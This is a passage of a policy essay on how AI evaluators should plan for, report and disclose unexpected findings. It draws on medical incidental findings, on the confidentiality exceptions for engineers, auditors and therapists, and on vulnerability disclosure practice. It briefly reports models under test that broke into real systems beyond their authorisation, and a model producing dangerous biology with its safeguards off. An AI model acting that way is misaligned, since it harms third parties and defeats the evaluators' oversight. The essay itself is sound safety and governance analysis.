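| Share that proved serious | 27.8% | 11.7% |

Examining every scan identified 16 more people with a serious condition but also produced 145 more false alarms, or about nine for each extra serious diagnosis. The ratio varied a lot by body part. In the full review, 4 of the 18 people flagged on brain scans alone had a serious condition, compared with 3 of the 68 flagged on body scans alone. Neither method's miss rate is known, because the researchers did not follow up people whose scans looked normal to the radiologists.

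The false alarms did some harm. About 90% of the 179 people had further medical assessment. Twelve people who turned out to have nothing serious had invasive procedures, as did 11 people with a serious diagnosis. About 17% of the people told of a finding reported an effect on their emotional wellbeing, and 9% an effect on their finances. *The impact of reporting magnetic resonance imaging incidental findings* reports more reassuring results from a larger Canadian study. About half of the people told of a severe abnormality felt more stressed, but 97% reported no change in their quality of life.

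The direct cost can look small when averaged over a whole study. Wolf and colleagues give an estimate of $24 to $34 per participant for follow-up imaging in research that uses CT scans of the colon, which also show the rest of the abdomen. Since about one participant in ten has a finding that needs follow-up, the cost for each of those people is roughly ten times higher, not counting any treatment.

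UK Biobank kept the radiographers' method for the rest of its planned 100,000 scans. It accepted that it would miss some serious illness in order to spare a larger number of people needless tests and avoid burdening the public health service. *Evolution of universal review and disclosure of MRI reports to research participants* describes an American institute whose ethics board instead requires a radiologist to review every research scan that shows readable anatomy.

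### What evaluators can borrow

The duty to plan ahead applies to AI almost unchanged. Since the summer of 2026, evaluators have known that a model in a hacking test may attack a real system, so that finding is now anticipatable. Dangerous biology from a general-purpose model with its safeguards off is also anticipatable, even in a test of software skills. An evaluation plan should cover both and set out a general process for findings that nobody could foresee.

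Medical researchers must also show their plan to an ethics board. AI evaluations don't usually need approval from a comparable body, so the plan is likely to be only as good as the evaluator and developer want. An outside reviewer could at least ask whether the plan leaves out an obvious danger.

The expert check is worth copying too. Radiographers at UK Biobank flagged 66 people, and radiologists dismissed 48 of those flags before anyone alarmed the participants. Medical researchers protect a volunteer by removing the name from the scan, but evaluators would need to do more. Removing the model's name from the biology pages would protect the developer's secrets, but the pages could be just as dangerous if the wrong person read them. Evaluators therefore have to choose the specialist carefully, as well as limit what the specialist learns about the model.

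Agreeing on categories in advance would save evaluators from arguing about what to report when a release is a week away. But evaluators should not copy Wolf and colleagues' rule against disclosing findings of unknown importance. A volunteer can do little with such a finding except worry or pay for more tests, whereas a developer may have specialists and earlier results that can establish its importance in an afternoon. *The Right to Know* proposes that researchers should report findings according to how well the participant can be expected to understand them, even if there is no medical benefit. By that standard, the developer should hear about the biology pages even though the programmers cannot interpret them.

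The medical case against a duty to look applies only partly to AI evaluators. Programmers are no better at screening for dangerous biology than psychologists are at screening for tumours, and a search would use up scarce testing time. But Richardson's concern about privacy is weaker when the private information belongs to a company rather than a patient. A false alarm given privately to a developer also does not lead to surgery on a healthy person, and missing a real danger could hurt many people. A full search of a model's logs might well be worth doing if it produced seven or eight false alarms for each serious danger it found, which was the ratio in UK Biobank's full review of scans. The ratio for AI could be much better or much worse.

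The geneticists' short list looks like a sensible compromise. Evaluators could agree to check every test for a few grave problems that an automated scanner can recognise and somebody can act on. Contact with computers outside the authorisation boundary would be an obvious first entry. Evaluators would not have to search for anything else, but they should not switch off logging or narrow what they read just to avoid learning something awkward.

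Evaluators should also say what they did not examine. If a report on a model's software skills never mentions biology, readers could assume the model poses no danger there, just as volunteers who hear nothing after a brain scan assume they are healthy.

### When the danger falls on someone else

Medicine's ideas of consent and the right not to know don't apply well to AI evaluation. An adult volunteer can reasonably decline to hear about a tumour, because they will bear most of the consequences. A developer that declined to hear about its model's skill with biological weapons would be risking other people's lives. Those people have not agreed to the test or the release, and an evaluator has no practical way to ask them.

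Medical ethics limits the right not to know when someone else would suffer. If parents do not want to know about a child's life-threatening condition that needs medical attention, Wolf and colleagues would override their refusal. If an adult has declined all findings, they would still have the researcher ask again before withholding one that is grave and treatable. UK Biobank requires all participants to consent to hearing about potentially serious findings, although 26% of those who answered a questionnaire wrongly thought they could opt out.

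The Presidential Commission similarly suggests that researchers who object to withholding lifesaving information may decline to enrol people who insist on not receiving it. An evaluator could likewise turn down work from a developer that refuses to hear about serious findings outside the mandate.

Medicine's usual answer about whom to tell is also a poor guide for AI evaluators. Wolf and colleagues want researchers to tell the participant directly, not the participant's doctor, so that the participant controls the information. Evaluators who followed that rule would tell the developer and let it decide who else should know. This is fine for a fault that only wastes the developer's computing budget, but it makes much less sense when a model has broken into another company's database, because that company needs to know even if the disclosure embarrasses the developer.

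The example of the plumber who finds termites has the same limitation, because termites mainly threaten the homeowner. A smell of gas would be a closer comparison. The plumber should tell the owner, but an explosion could also kill the neighbours, and the owner's wish for privacy would be a weak reason not to warn them.

Partial entrustment rests on permission to collect private information, which an evaluator gets from the developer. The people a model might harm have given no such permission and may not know the evaluator exists, so partial entrustment does not explain what the evaluator owes them, or what the plumber owes the neighbours. Those duties rest instead on the general duty of rescue. Miller and colleagues take their version from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that if we can prevent something very bad by making only a slight or moderate sacrifice, it is wrong not to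 do so.

They do not think this duty would oblige a doctor on the subway to tell a stranger about a suspicious mole. Expert help with a biological weapon would be far more serious, so the duty could apply to an evaluator who had good reason to believe the danger was real. But a nonprofit that warned outsiders might lose access to future models or be sued for breaking its agreement, which could be more than a moderate sacrifice. The duty is therefore easier to defend if contracts and laws reduce these risks.

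Some medical findings involve danger to other people, but the main frameworks mostly set them aside. Wolf and colleagues mention that many American states require researchers to report signs of child or elder abuse to the authorities, then concentrate on scans and genes. In abuse cases, the law does not leave the decision to the suspected abuser. A therapist whose patient threatens to hurt someone faces a similar conflict, which is closer to the evaluator's problem than a tumour on a volunteer's scan is.

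## When engineers, auditors and therapists must break a client's confidence

Engineers, auditors and therapists promise their clients confidentiality, as contracted evaluators do. Sometimes they learn during a job that someone outside the agreement is in danger. All three professions limit the promise in such cases.

The general argument for disclosure is that a client may keep its own secrets, but not when doing so endangers people who never agreed to the contract. Those people usually cannot discover the danger themselves, and the professional already knows about it. The main objection is that clients will reveal less if they expect a professional to disclose it, which could leave everyone less safe.

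### Engineers

The Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes rulings on ethical dilemmas. Case 89-7, *Duty To Report Safety Violations*, is close to the nonprofit's situation. A client who was selling an occupied 60-year-old apartment building hired an engineer to check its structure and keep the report confidential. The structure was sound, but the client told the engineer in confidence that the electrical and mechanical systems violated safety codes. The client did not intend to repair anything before the sale.

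The engineer did not specialise in either kind of system but realised that the faults could injure the occupants, and told the client so. The engineer mentioned the conversation briefly in the confidential report and told nobody else.

The Board ruled that it was unethical not to tell the public authorities. One provision of NSPE's code of ethics forbids engineers to disclose a client's business affairs without consent and has no exception, but another lets them reveal information if the law or the code authorises or requires it. The Board acknowledged that its earlier rulings had not made clear which parts of the code could release an engineer from secrecy, and decided that the duty to hold public safety "paramount" could do so. The code also requires engineers to notify an appropriate authority if someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life or property.

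The danger in Case 90-5 was more urgent. Tenants had sued their landlord over defects that affected the use of their building, and the landlord's lawyer hired an engineer as an expert witness. The engineer found structural defects that the tenants had not mentioned, and believed these were an immediate threat to their safety. The lawyer said the lawsuit made the findings confidential, and the engineer kept quiet. NSPE ruled that the engineer should have told both the tenants and the authorities, because engineers have superior technical knowledge and are licensed by the state.

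The duty of confidentiality still applies when nobody is in danger. In an earlier case, an engineer inspected a house for its prospective buyers, found only minor problems, and sent a copy of the report to the sellers' estate agent. The buyers complained that this weakened their bargaining position, and the Board agreed with them.

The nonprofit's programmers resemble the engineer in Case 89-7 because the danger is outside their field. But that engineer's client had admitted that the systems violated the codes, so nobody needed to check. In Case 90-5, the engineer was apparently competent to judge the defects. Neither ruling covers a professional who suspects a danger but cannot assess it.

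An older ruling by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) helps clarify what to disclose. An engineer learned that a client had presented data at a public hearing to show that it complied with the rules, although the engineer's findings indicated a danger. NSPE held that the engineer had to report those findings to the authority, and that this would not reveal the client's technical processes or business affairs.

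NSPE's rulings are not law, but some professional rules impose a similar duty. *Engineers Duty to the Public, Lessons from Florida* (Weidemann, 2023) paraphrases one such rule. Under it, design professionals must report a client's or employer's decision to a public official if the decision goes against their advice, breaks the law and endangers the public. They must also either refuse to consent to the decision or stop working for the client.

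Engineers can still find it hard to know when the duty ends. In another case, an owner told an engineer to have no further involvement in a project. Weeks later, the engineer noticed that nobody had repaired a structural fault in the roof. NSPE called balancing safety and confidentiality one of the more difficult dilemmas engineers face, and wrote that the answer generally depends on the facts of each case.

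### Auditors

American auditors have a more precise procedure. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added to the U.S. Code in 1995, applies when an auditor of a public company comes across a possible illegal act:

1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the company's accounts, including through fines and damages.
2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
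3. The auditor reports its conclusions to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure would justify resigning or departing from a standard audit report.
4. The board has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, and to give the auditor a copy of the notice.
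5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. The auditor may resign, but it must still send the report.

The regulator should therefore hear within two business days of the auditor's report to the board. The earlier steps have no fixed deadline, so the investigation could still take months.

Several parts of this procedure would suit AI evaluation. The company gets a last chance to report itself, and the auditor must receive a copy of the notice, so it doesn't have to trust the board's word. No private party can sue the auditor over the contents of its report to the SEC, but the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send one. An auditor that quits must still report, whereas an AI evaluator that quit in protest would have no comparable duty and might still be bound by its promise of secrecy.

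Section 10A's trigger for reporting would suit AI evaluators poorly, though. The section protects investors, so auditors must tell the SEC about an illegal act that endangers the public only if it also materially affects the company's accounts. And a developer may not have broken any law by building a model that can give expert help with a biological weapon.

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants has a broader code, which since 2017 has covered breaches of public health, safety and environmental law as well as fraud. Accountants normally raise a problem with management and the board first, then consider whether to go further. They may tell an appropriate authority without the client's consent, unless local law forbids it. They may tell the authority immediately if they expect an imminent breach that would substantially harm investors, creditors, employees or the public.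 The code leaves more to the accountant's judgement than Section 10A does, but it would cover more of the harms that concern AI evaluators.

### Therapists

The best-known rule for therapists comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the lawsuit, Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, but released him after he appeared rational and promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further action to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

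The court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that the patient presents a serious danger of violence to that person. This may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step.

Under American law, people generally have no duty to warn others about a dangerous person. The court relied on an exception for those who have a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the victim. The psychologist's relationship with Poddar was enough. The campus police had no such relationship with Poddar or his victim, so they had no duty to warn. It is unclear whether a contract to test a developer's model would create such a relationship.

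The majority recognised that therapy depends on privacy, but concluded that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". It said therapists should disclose a confidence only when necessary to avert danger, and should do so discreetly. Psychiatrists had argued that their predictions of violence were more often wrong than right. The majority replied that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings, and that warning a victim was much less drastic than locking up a patient.

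Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He objected to holding therapists liable for dangers they should have predicted but did not, which he said would mean entering "the wonderland of clairvoyance". His narrower rule would suit AI evaluators better for now, because no accepted standard defines what a competent tester of software skills should notice about biology.

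### Did patients stop confiding?

Justice Clark dissented. He worried that some people would avoid treatment, that others would hide their violent thoughts, and that a warning would destroy the trust on which treatment depends. Therapists who feared lawsuits might also commit harmless patients to hospital. He predicted that the duty would increase violence overall.

The main statistical evidence supports him. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared changes in homicide rates across American states that adopted different laws at different times. Laws that required therapists to warn increased homicides by 5%, or about 0.4 per 100,000 people. An earlier version, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), found no significant effect from laws that merely allowed a warning. Mandatory laws had a larger effect on killings by someone the victim knew, as one would expect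 if the laws were responsible. They had little apparent effect on manslaughter, robbery or theft.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share were similar, mandatory laws would have had to increase killings by this group by about half to raise the total by 5%. Some of the increase could have come from people outside this group if the laws also deterred people from seeking treatment. But homicide rates changed a great deal between 1981 and 2003, and good measures of one likely cause, crack cocaine, are scarce.

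Evidence that patients became more secretive comes mostly from therapists. In surveys that Edwards cites, 25% of therapists in 1978 and 60% in 1993 said patients were more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts or other sensitive matters. Edwards notes that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because the duty exposed them to lawsuits.

Many therapists also misunderstand the duty. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) describes a survey in which 76% of psychologists chose the wrong description of their state's law, although only 10% said they were uncertain about it. If therapists cannot tell these laws apart, the differences between them are less likely to have such a large effect on patients. In the same survey, 41% wrongly believed that they should warn the victim and the police even when the threat seemed unlikely or uncertain. A vague duty to report AI dangers could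 likewise lead evaluators to warn too often.

How therapists give a warning also seems to matter. Johnson and colleagues cite a 1982 study in which therapists reported that a warning helped the relationship or made no difference if they had discussed it with the patient first. Warnings given without that discussion damaged the relationship. *Psychotherapeutic approaches* notes that when therapists explain the limits of confidentiality in advance, some people may say less, but others may trust the therapist more for being honest.

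Clark's worry is therefore plausible, and there is some evidence for it, but I would not put much weight on the figure of 5%.

### What the rules have in common

| | Engineers (NSPE) | Auditors (Section 10A) | Therapists (*Tarasoff*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Threat to public health or safety | Illegal act with a material effect on the accounts | Serious danger of violence |
| People at risk | Occupants, neighbours or the wider public | Investors | An intended victim |
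| Client's chance to act first | Yes, unless the danger is immediate | Always | Not required |
| Who hears | Public authorities, and tenants if the danger is immediate | The SEC | The victim, the police or others who can help |
| Time limit | None fixed | One business day for the board, then one for the auditor | None fixed |

All three rules require a serious danger and identify who should be told about it. They differ most on whether the client must first have failed to act. It makes sense for engineers and auditors to give the client a chance to fix the problem, since a landlord can repair a building and a board can correct its accounts. Therapists have less reason to wait, because a patient who intends to kill someone is much less likely to prevent the harm.

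A developer is usually more like the landlord. It can delay a release or restore a safeguard, and the programmers should give it the chance to do so. But if a model has already attacked another company, that company is an identifiable victim and needs the information, as the tenants did in Case 90-5.

The biology pages could put almost anyone at risk, so there is no identifiable victim. That would be an obstacle under a rule like *Tarasoff*, but not under the engineers' duty to the public. None of the three rules would yet justify going to an outside authority, because the programmers have not established that the danger is serious and the developer has not refused to act. If a specialist confirmed the danger and the developer went ahead with the release anyway, the engineers' rule would justify reporting it to an outside authority.

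### What evaluators lack

An engineer who reports a client can cite the duties that come with a state licence. AI evaluators generally have no licence that they could lose for staying silent. They also generally lack a professional body that could defend them if they report a danger, and the developer could describe their report as a breach of contract.

Engineers can compare a building's wiring with a safety code, and auditors follow accepted standards. OpenAI's thresholds for dangerous capabilities are useful, but the company wrote them for itself and can change them. An evaluator and a developer could agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether its behavior was dangerous enough to report.

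Finally, someone has to be ready to receive the report. Auditors can go to the SEC, but therapists often call the police, who may be less prepared. *A 20-year follow-up survey of police officers' experience with Tarasoff warnings* (Guina, Dornfeld and Pinals, 2022) covered 88 officers in Michigan. Only 31% reported that their station had a policy on such warnings, and 10% knew of the *Tarasoff* case. Of those who had received a warning, 96% had taken at least one step in response, most often telling other officers. Few officers answered the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

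A government office that received the biology pages with no plan for handling them might be worse off than those officers, who can at least recognize a death threat. It would need someone who could assess the material, a secure place to keep it, and the authority to act on it. Laws on AI reporting are new and differ from place to place.

### Would developers share less?

Clark's three fears have counterparts in AI. A developer worried that evaluators will report to outsiders might not hire one. It might withhold the model's raw reasoning or the version of the model without safeguards. Its staff might also become guarded with evaluators they had previously helped.

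The comparison with therapy is weaker in one respect. A therapist learns about a threat mainly from the patient, whereas an evaluator can find a danger by testing the model. A developer that grants proper access cannot choose what the tests reveal, and it may not know about the danger beforehand.

In Case 90-5, the engineer found the defects by inspecting the building, which the landlord could have prevented only by refusing the inspection, but in Case 89-7 the client volunteered the information. After that ruling, a shrewd seller would not mention the wiring. The objection is therefore strongest for embedded evaluators, who may learn a good deal from conversations with employees. A rule that made them report every worrying remark could end those conversations, but evaluators should still be able to report a grave and imminent danger, however they learned of it.

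If a duty covered every evaluator, developers at least could not avoid it by switching evaluators. American public companies must have an audit, and if they change auditors, Section 10A binds the new one too. Most outside testing of AI models is voluntary, so developers could still commission less of it unless a law or their customers required it.

Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that disclosure would drive developers away. OpenAI thanked UK AISI even though the institute published quickly, and Anthropic gave METR broad access after its own break-ins became public. But both companies were under intense public scrutiny, and neither case shows what a developer would do if it could refuse access unnoticed.

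Even if Edwards's results favour a right to report over a duty, a right has a drawback for evaluators who depend on developers for access, because a developer can press them not to use it. An auditor under the same pressure from a client can answer that the law requires a report.

Whether evaluators should have a duty to report or only a right to do so probably depends on the finding. If a model has attacked a real organisation's systems, it would be reasonable to give evaluators a duty to make sure the organisation is told. Deciding whether a model's capabilities are dangerous takes far more judgement, and a duty to report every suspicion could lead evaluators to report unlikely dangers, like the psychologists who would warn the police about unlikely threats. Evaluators who find such capabilities should have a right to go to an agreed authority once a specialist has confirmed a serious danger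 and the developer has failed to deal with it.

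## Whom to tell first, how long to wait and what to withhold

Engineers, auditors and therapists usually deal with one client and one danger, but an evaluator may have to warn several companies about a weakness that criminals could use as soon as they hear of it. Computer security specialists have faced this problem for decades and have fairly exact rules about whom to tell and how long to wait.

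### What penetration testers do

Penetration testers attack a client's computer systems, with the client's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. They first write rules of engagement, which the head of the test team and the client's senior managers sign. The template in the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the American standards agency NIST, has space for the systems that testers may attack and for an "exclude list" of those they may not. If another company hosts part of the client's network, it usually has to consent in writing too.

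NIST also wants testers to verify that the public addresses they plan to attack belong to the client. Evaluators could similarly check that the names of their invented targets don't belong to real systems. In 2026, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into a real system that shared its name with a fictional one, and a quick search might have prevented it.

Testers put most findings in a final report but report critical flaws as soon as they discover them. If they gain administrator access to an important system, for example, they immediately notify a contact named in the rules of engagement, or a second contact if the first is away.

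When testers are unsure whether a system is in scope, they meet the client's contact to settle it, and they normally need written permission to depart from the plan. An AI model in the middle of a run may carry on without asking, so evaluators need the kind of monitor that Anthropic asks its outside testers to use.

Testers sometimes find that a real intruder has already broken in. NIST recommends that they report this immediately and stop testing the systems involved while the client responds, though they can often continue testing other systems. The rules of engagement should specify in advance who can restart the test. Under *Post Exploitation*, part of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), testers also save their logs, hash them (compute a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change), and then give them to the client. The logs help the client tell the testers'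 actions from the intruder's.

AI evaluators could adopt nearly all of this, but their client is in a different position. A penetration tester's client usually owns the systems under attack, so telling the client also tells the victim. An AI evaluator's client is the developer, while the victim of a model's unsanctioned action is usually a third party. PTES bars testers from sharing data with third parties without the client's consent and leaves the response to a break-in to the client. Under these rules, as under the medical rule of telling only the participant, a hospital attacked by a model would depend on the developer for a warning.

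### How long security researchers wait

Outside researchers who find a flaw in a product usually follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the product's maker (the vendor) privately, give it time to distribute a fix, and then publish the details so that users know why they should install the fix and other researchers can learn from the flaw. Vendors often want more time, so researchers need a rule for when to stop waiting.

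CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes researchers' reports on to the vendors concerned. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it normally makes a vulnerability public 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. It considers this a tough deadline for a large organisation. It tells vendors its publication plans in advance and posts their statements even when they disagree with its assessment.

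Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, including Google's own, gives vendors 90 days to release a fix. If they do, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, to give users time to install it (Google Project Zero, 2019).

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limit | 45 days | 90 days |
| Extension | By negotiation, for instance if the fix requires changing an industry standard | 14 days, if the vendor commits to a fix within them |
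| Attackers already using the flaw | Probably sooner, with no fixed number of days | 7 days |
| No fix when time runs out | Normally publishes | Publishes |

Once attackers are using a flaw, secrecy mostly keeps their victims uninformed. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* calls an embargo "effectively moot" at that point and recommends that everyone involved publish whatever advice they have, even if no fix is ready. Google has not always done so. It has extended its disclosure deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases, but four of those involved flaws that attackers were using, and in three of the four the 7-day deadline grew to about 100 days.

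Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, includes a recent case that shows how the limits work in practice. It involves a flaw in VirtualBox, an Oracle program that runs one operating system inside another.

| Date in 2026 | Day | What happened, or would have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | 0 | Project Zero reported the flaw to Oracle |
| 17 August | 7 | Approximate date for the public list to show the vendor, product and deadline. If attackers had been using the flaw, its limit would have expired |
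| 15 September | 36 | Oracle released a fix |
| 24 September | 45 | CERT/CC's limit would have expired |
| 15 October | 66 | Project Zero could publish the details, 30 days after the fix |
| 8 November | 90 | Without a fix, Project Zero's limit would have expired |

Samsung was less consistent with three flaws that Project Zero reported on 3 August. It fixed one on 8 September and another on 6 October, but had not fixed the third when the time limit expired on 1 November.

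Before adopting the 90-day rule, Google's researchers had let vendors set the timetable for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. By July 2025, vendors had released fixes on time for 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws covered by the rule. The team is judging its own policy, and it acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over other people's. A developer might feel less pressure from a little-known nonprofit.

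### Where AI findings differ

A developer can't remove a model's knowledge of biology as cleanly as a patch removes a software flaw. It can train the model to refuse, add filters, limit who gets access or postpone the release, but a determined user may get around the safeguards. The evaluator and the developer therefore need to agree on what would count as a fix. A new test of the safeguards by someone outside the company would be better evidence than the developer's assurance that they exist.

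Even an excellent safeguard protects only one model, and other models may later reach the same ability. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) therefore proposes warning people who can prepare society for a capability, as well as those who can restrict the model. Developers and other finders would send evidence to a coordinator, which would pass the important reports to "defenders" in government and industry before the public learned of them. If a model were very good at hacking, for example, the government and developers could use it to help defend critical infrastructure.

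A fixed deadline of 45 or 90 days has little to do with how long defenders need. A company might fix a vulnerable program in a week, while preparing for a new biological threat could take years. An evaluator can't reasonably keep a finding secret for years, especially if other developers are about to release similar models. It makes more sense to set a short deadline for the developer's first response and a date for reviewing what the public should know.

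Once a developer has released a model's weights, as with Kimi K3, it cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded, so warning the developer mainly helps with its next model. The evaluator should put more effort into warning the sites that host the weights and the people who can defend against misuse.

For an unreleased model, the deadline may therefore be the release date. The nonprofit found the biology pages a week before launch, so a 45-day limit would expire more than five weeks after customers got access. The programmers should instead count backwards from the launch. The 72-hour limit in the draft clause on unexpected findings would leave time for a specialist to read the pages and for the developer to postpone the release if the specialist is worried.

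A release date is an awkward deadline because the developer controls it. The developer could launch early, or start using the model widely inside the company before launch. The evaluation agreement should require the developer to tell the evaluator about either change while a serious finding is unresolved.

### Warning other developers

The 2025 proposal that Longpre and Appel summarise covers flaws that carry over from one company's model to another's. Whoever finds one would complete a standard AI Flaw Report with the system, the time, a description of the flaw, instructions for reproducing it, the policies it violates, and tags to help recipients judge its priority. If the flaw is in what the model writes, the report should also include statistics on how often the relevant prompts produce it.

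A flaw that several models share is riskier to report before a fix exists, because instructions that work on one model may work on the others. The proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would pass on reports, set a waiting period for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how recipients could subscribe to reports by tag. For instance, Meta might follow reports about its Llama 3.3 model, while a government agency might follow reports of flaws that could affect cybersecurity.

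*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The number of questions ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight had some way to coordinate with other organisations, but recipients rarely passed reports on to others who needed them. Many of the AI researchers consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

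Longpre and colleagues then built a reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, with help from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It requires answers to only six questions and can send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. People can also download the report and send it themselves. By June 2026, the project had commitments from recipients to accept reports, which is weaker than agreeing to act on them.

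FLARE-AI is also meant for AI systems already in use. Under terms like OpenAI's, the nonprofit would need permission to send the biology pages through FLARE-AI. The comparison by Longpre and colleagues lists no route to public disclosure for it, so someone else would still have to decide when to tell the public.

CERT/CC and Google Project Zero differ on whether to tell companies other than the one responsible for the fix. CERT/CC may share a flaw before publication with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products are not vulnerable. Project Zero normally refuses requests for this kind of early sharing. It has seen the practice increase the risk of leaks, delay fixes and lead to inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

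But a company that relies on someone else's component may need to know that a fix is coming. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, points out that users are safe only once they install the fix, which may be long after the component's maker has finished it. Project Zero therefore began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces that it has made a report but doesn't describe the flaw. Other companies can then ask the vendor about it. App makers that build on another company's AI model could benefit from similar notices.

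A contracted evaluator that suspects a rival's model has the same capability should normally first tell the developer that hired it, because that developer's earlier tests may have settled the matter. In the same message, the evaluator can ask the developer to warn the other companies or let the evaluator do so, and can set a date for an answer.

Another developer needs to know only what to test for and which safeguards to switch off for the test. It can run the test on its own model, so it does not need the original prompt or output, or the first developer's name. If it is about to release weights, it should be warned before the specialist has finished checking, while it can still stop the release.

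A competitor that is told an unusual ability is possible might try to build it, and may guess whose model was involved. These are good reasons to leave out details, but not to say nothing if the ability could help someone cause mass harm. If the developer refuses to let the evaluator warn anyone, the evaluator could ask to test the competitor's public model separately. It would be wise to get legal advice first, because the idea for the test came from confidential work.

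### When outsiders have already suffered harm

If a model has already attacked someone's systems, the developer should not get a head start over the victim. The evaluator should stop the run and preserve the evidence, then give notice in roughly this order:

1. On the same day, tell the victim and any platform that can remove what the model left behind. Give them the dates, the systems involved, any passwords or data the model obtained, and the name of someone who can answer questions.
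2. Tell the model's developer and the company running the test environment at the same time, without waiting for either to approve the message to the victim. They may have logs that reveal further victims.
3. Within a day or so, warn other customers of the same test environment, since their models may be doing the same thing.
4. Tell the public once the victims have had a chance to protect themselves, and leave out their names unless they agree.

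The evaluator may also need to tell public authorities early, depending on the law and the kind of harm. They should not wait for a full explanation of the model's behaviour before taking any of these steps.

A victim can be hard to reach, as Anthropic found in July. The evaluator could try the company that hosts the victim's website, or ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. If it still gets no answer after several days and others remain at risk, it may have to publish. The published account should include enough technical information, such as the date and the type of system, for the victim to recognise the incident, but should not reveal to other attackers whom to target.

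A different order makes sense when only the developer can stop the harm. If a model already in public use is helping customers attack a hospital, the developer may be able to block those accounts within minutes. The evaluator should call the developer first and the hospital immediately afterwards.

### What makes information dangerous

A finding about biological weapons could help the people it is meant to protect against. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He describes several kinds, some of which apply directly to the nonprofit's pages.

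A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. If the pages contain working instructions, those instructions are a data hazard, and so is a prompt that reliably produces them. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person could develop without further help, such as Bostrom's example of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. The evaluator might therefore need to withhold the basic method described in the pages, even after removing every quantity and step.

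An attention hazard arises when somebody points out which of many known facts are especially useful for doing harm. The biology pages might contain only textbook material and still be dangerous if the model has picked out the few passages most useful for doing harm. A specialist who checks only whether the information is already public could miss the danger.

Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea may conclude that it is valuable. A report that names a particular virus in a heading and then redacts two pages would run that risk. It would be better to describe the field broadly and use the same wording for every finding of that kind.

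If any customer can get the same pages by asking a simple question, withholding the evaluator's copy protects very little until the developer changes the model. In that case, the most sensitive information may be that the question works.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced a similar decision in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but it did not spread between people. Fouchier had submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

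The US government sought advice from its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which had no legal power over publication. On 21 November, after five and a half weeks of study, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with selected people, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

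The journals agreed in principle, provided the US government found a way to get the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them. In February 2012, 22 experts meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that this was impractical and that the papers should appear in full. Butler notes in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that most of the experts were flu researchers. Another scientist told Butler that many people in the field had already seen the papers, so there was little to gain by restricting them.

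The board met again in March to consider revised versions and new evidence. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further changes. The majority thought neither paper would immediately enable misuse, and that the results might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse and doubted that its benefits would come soon.

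The failure to arrange secure sharing also mattered. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction could not work because there was no good international way to get the details to those who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May.

Evaluators should decide who may see dangerous details, and set up a secure way to reach those people, before they have anything to send. The board complained that science lacked such a system, and said institutions should identify risky research well before a paper is ready to publish. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends agreeing on criteria for redaction and giving genuine researchers different levels of access, with a record of who looked at what. An evaluator could adopt both on a small scale.

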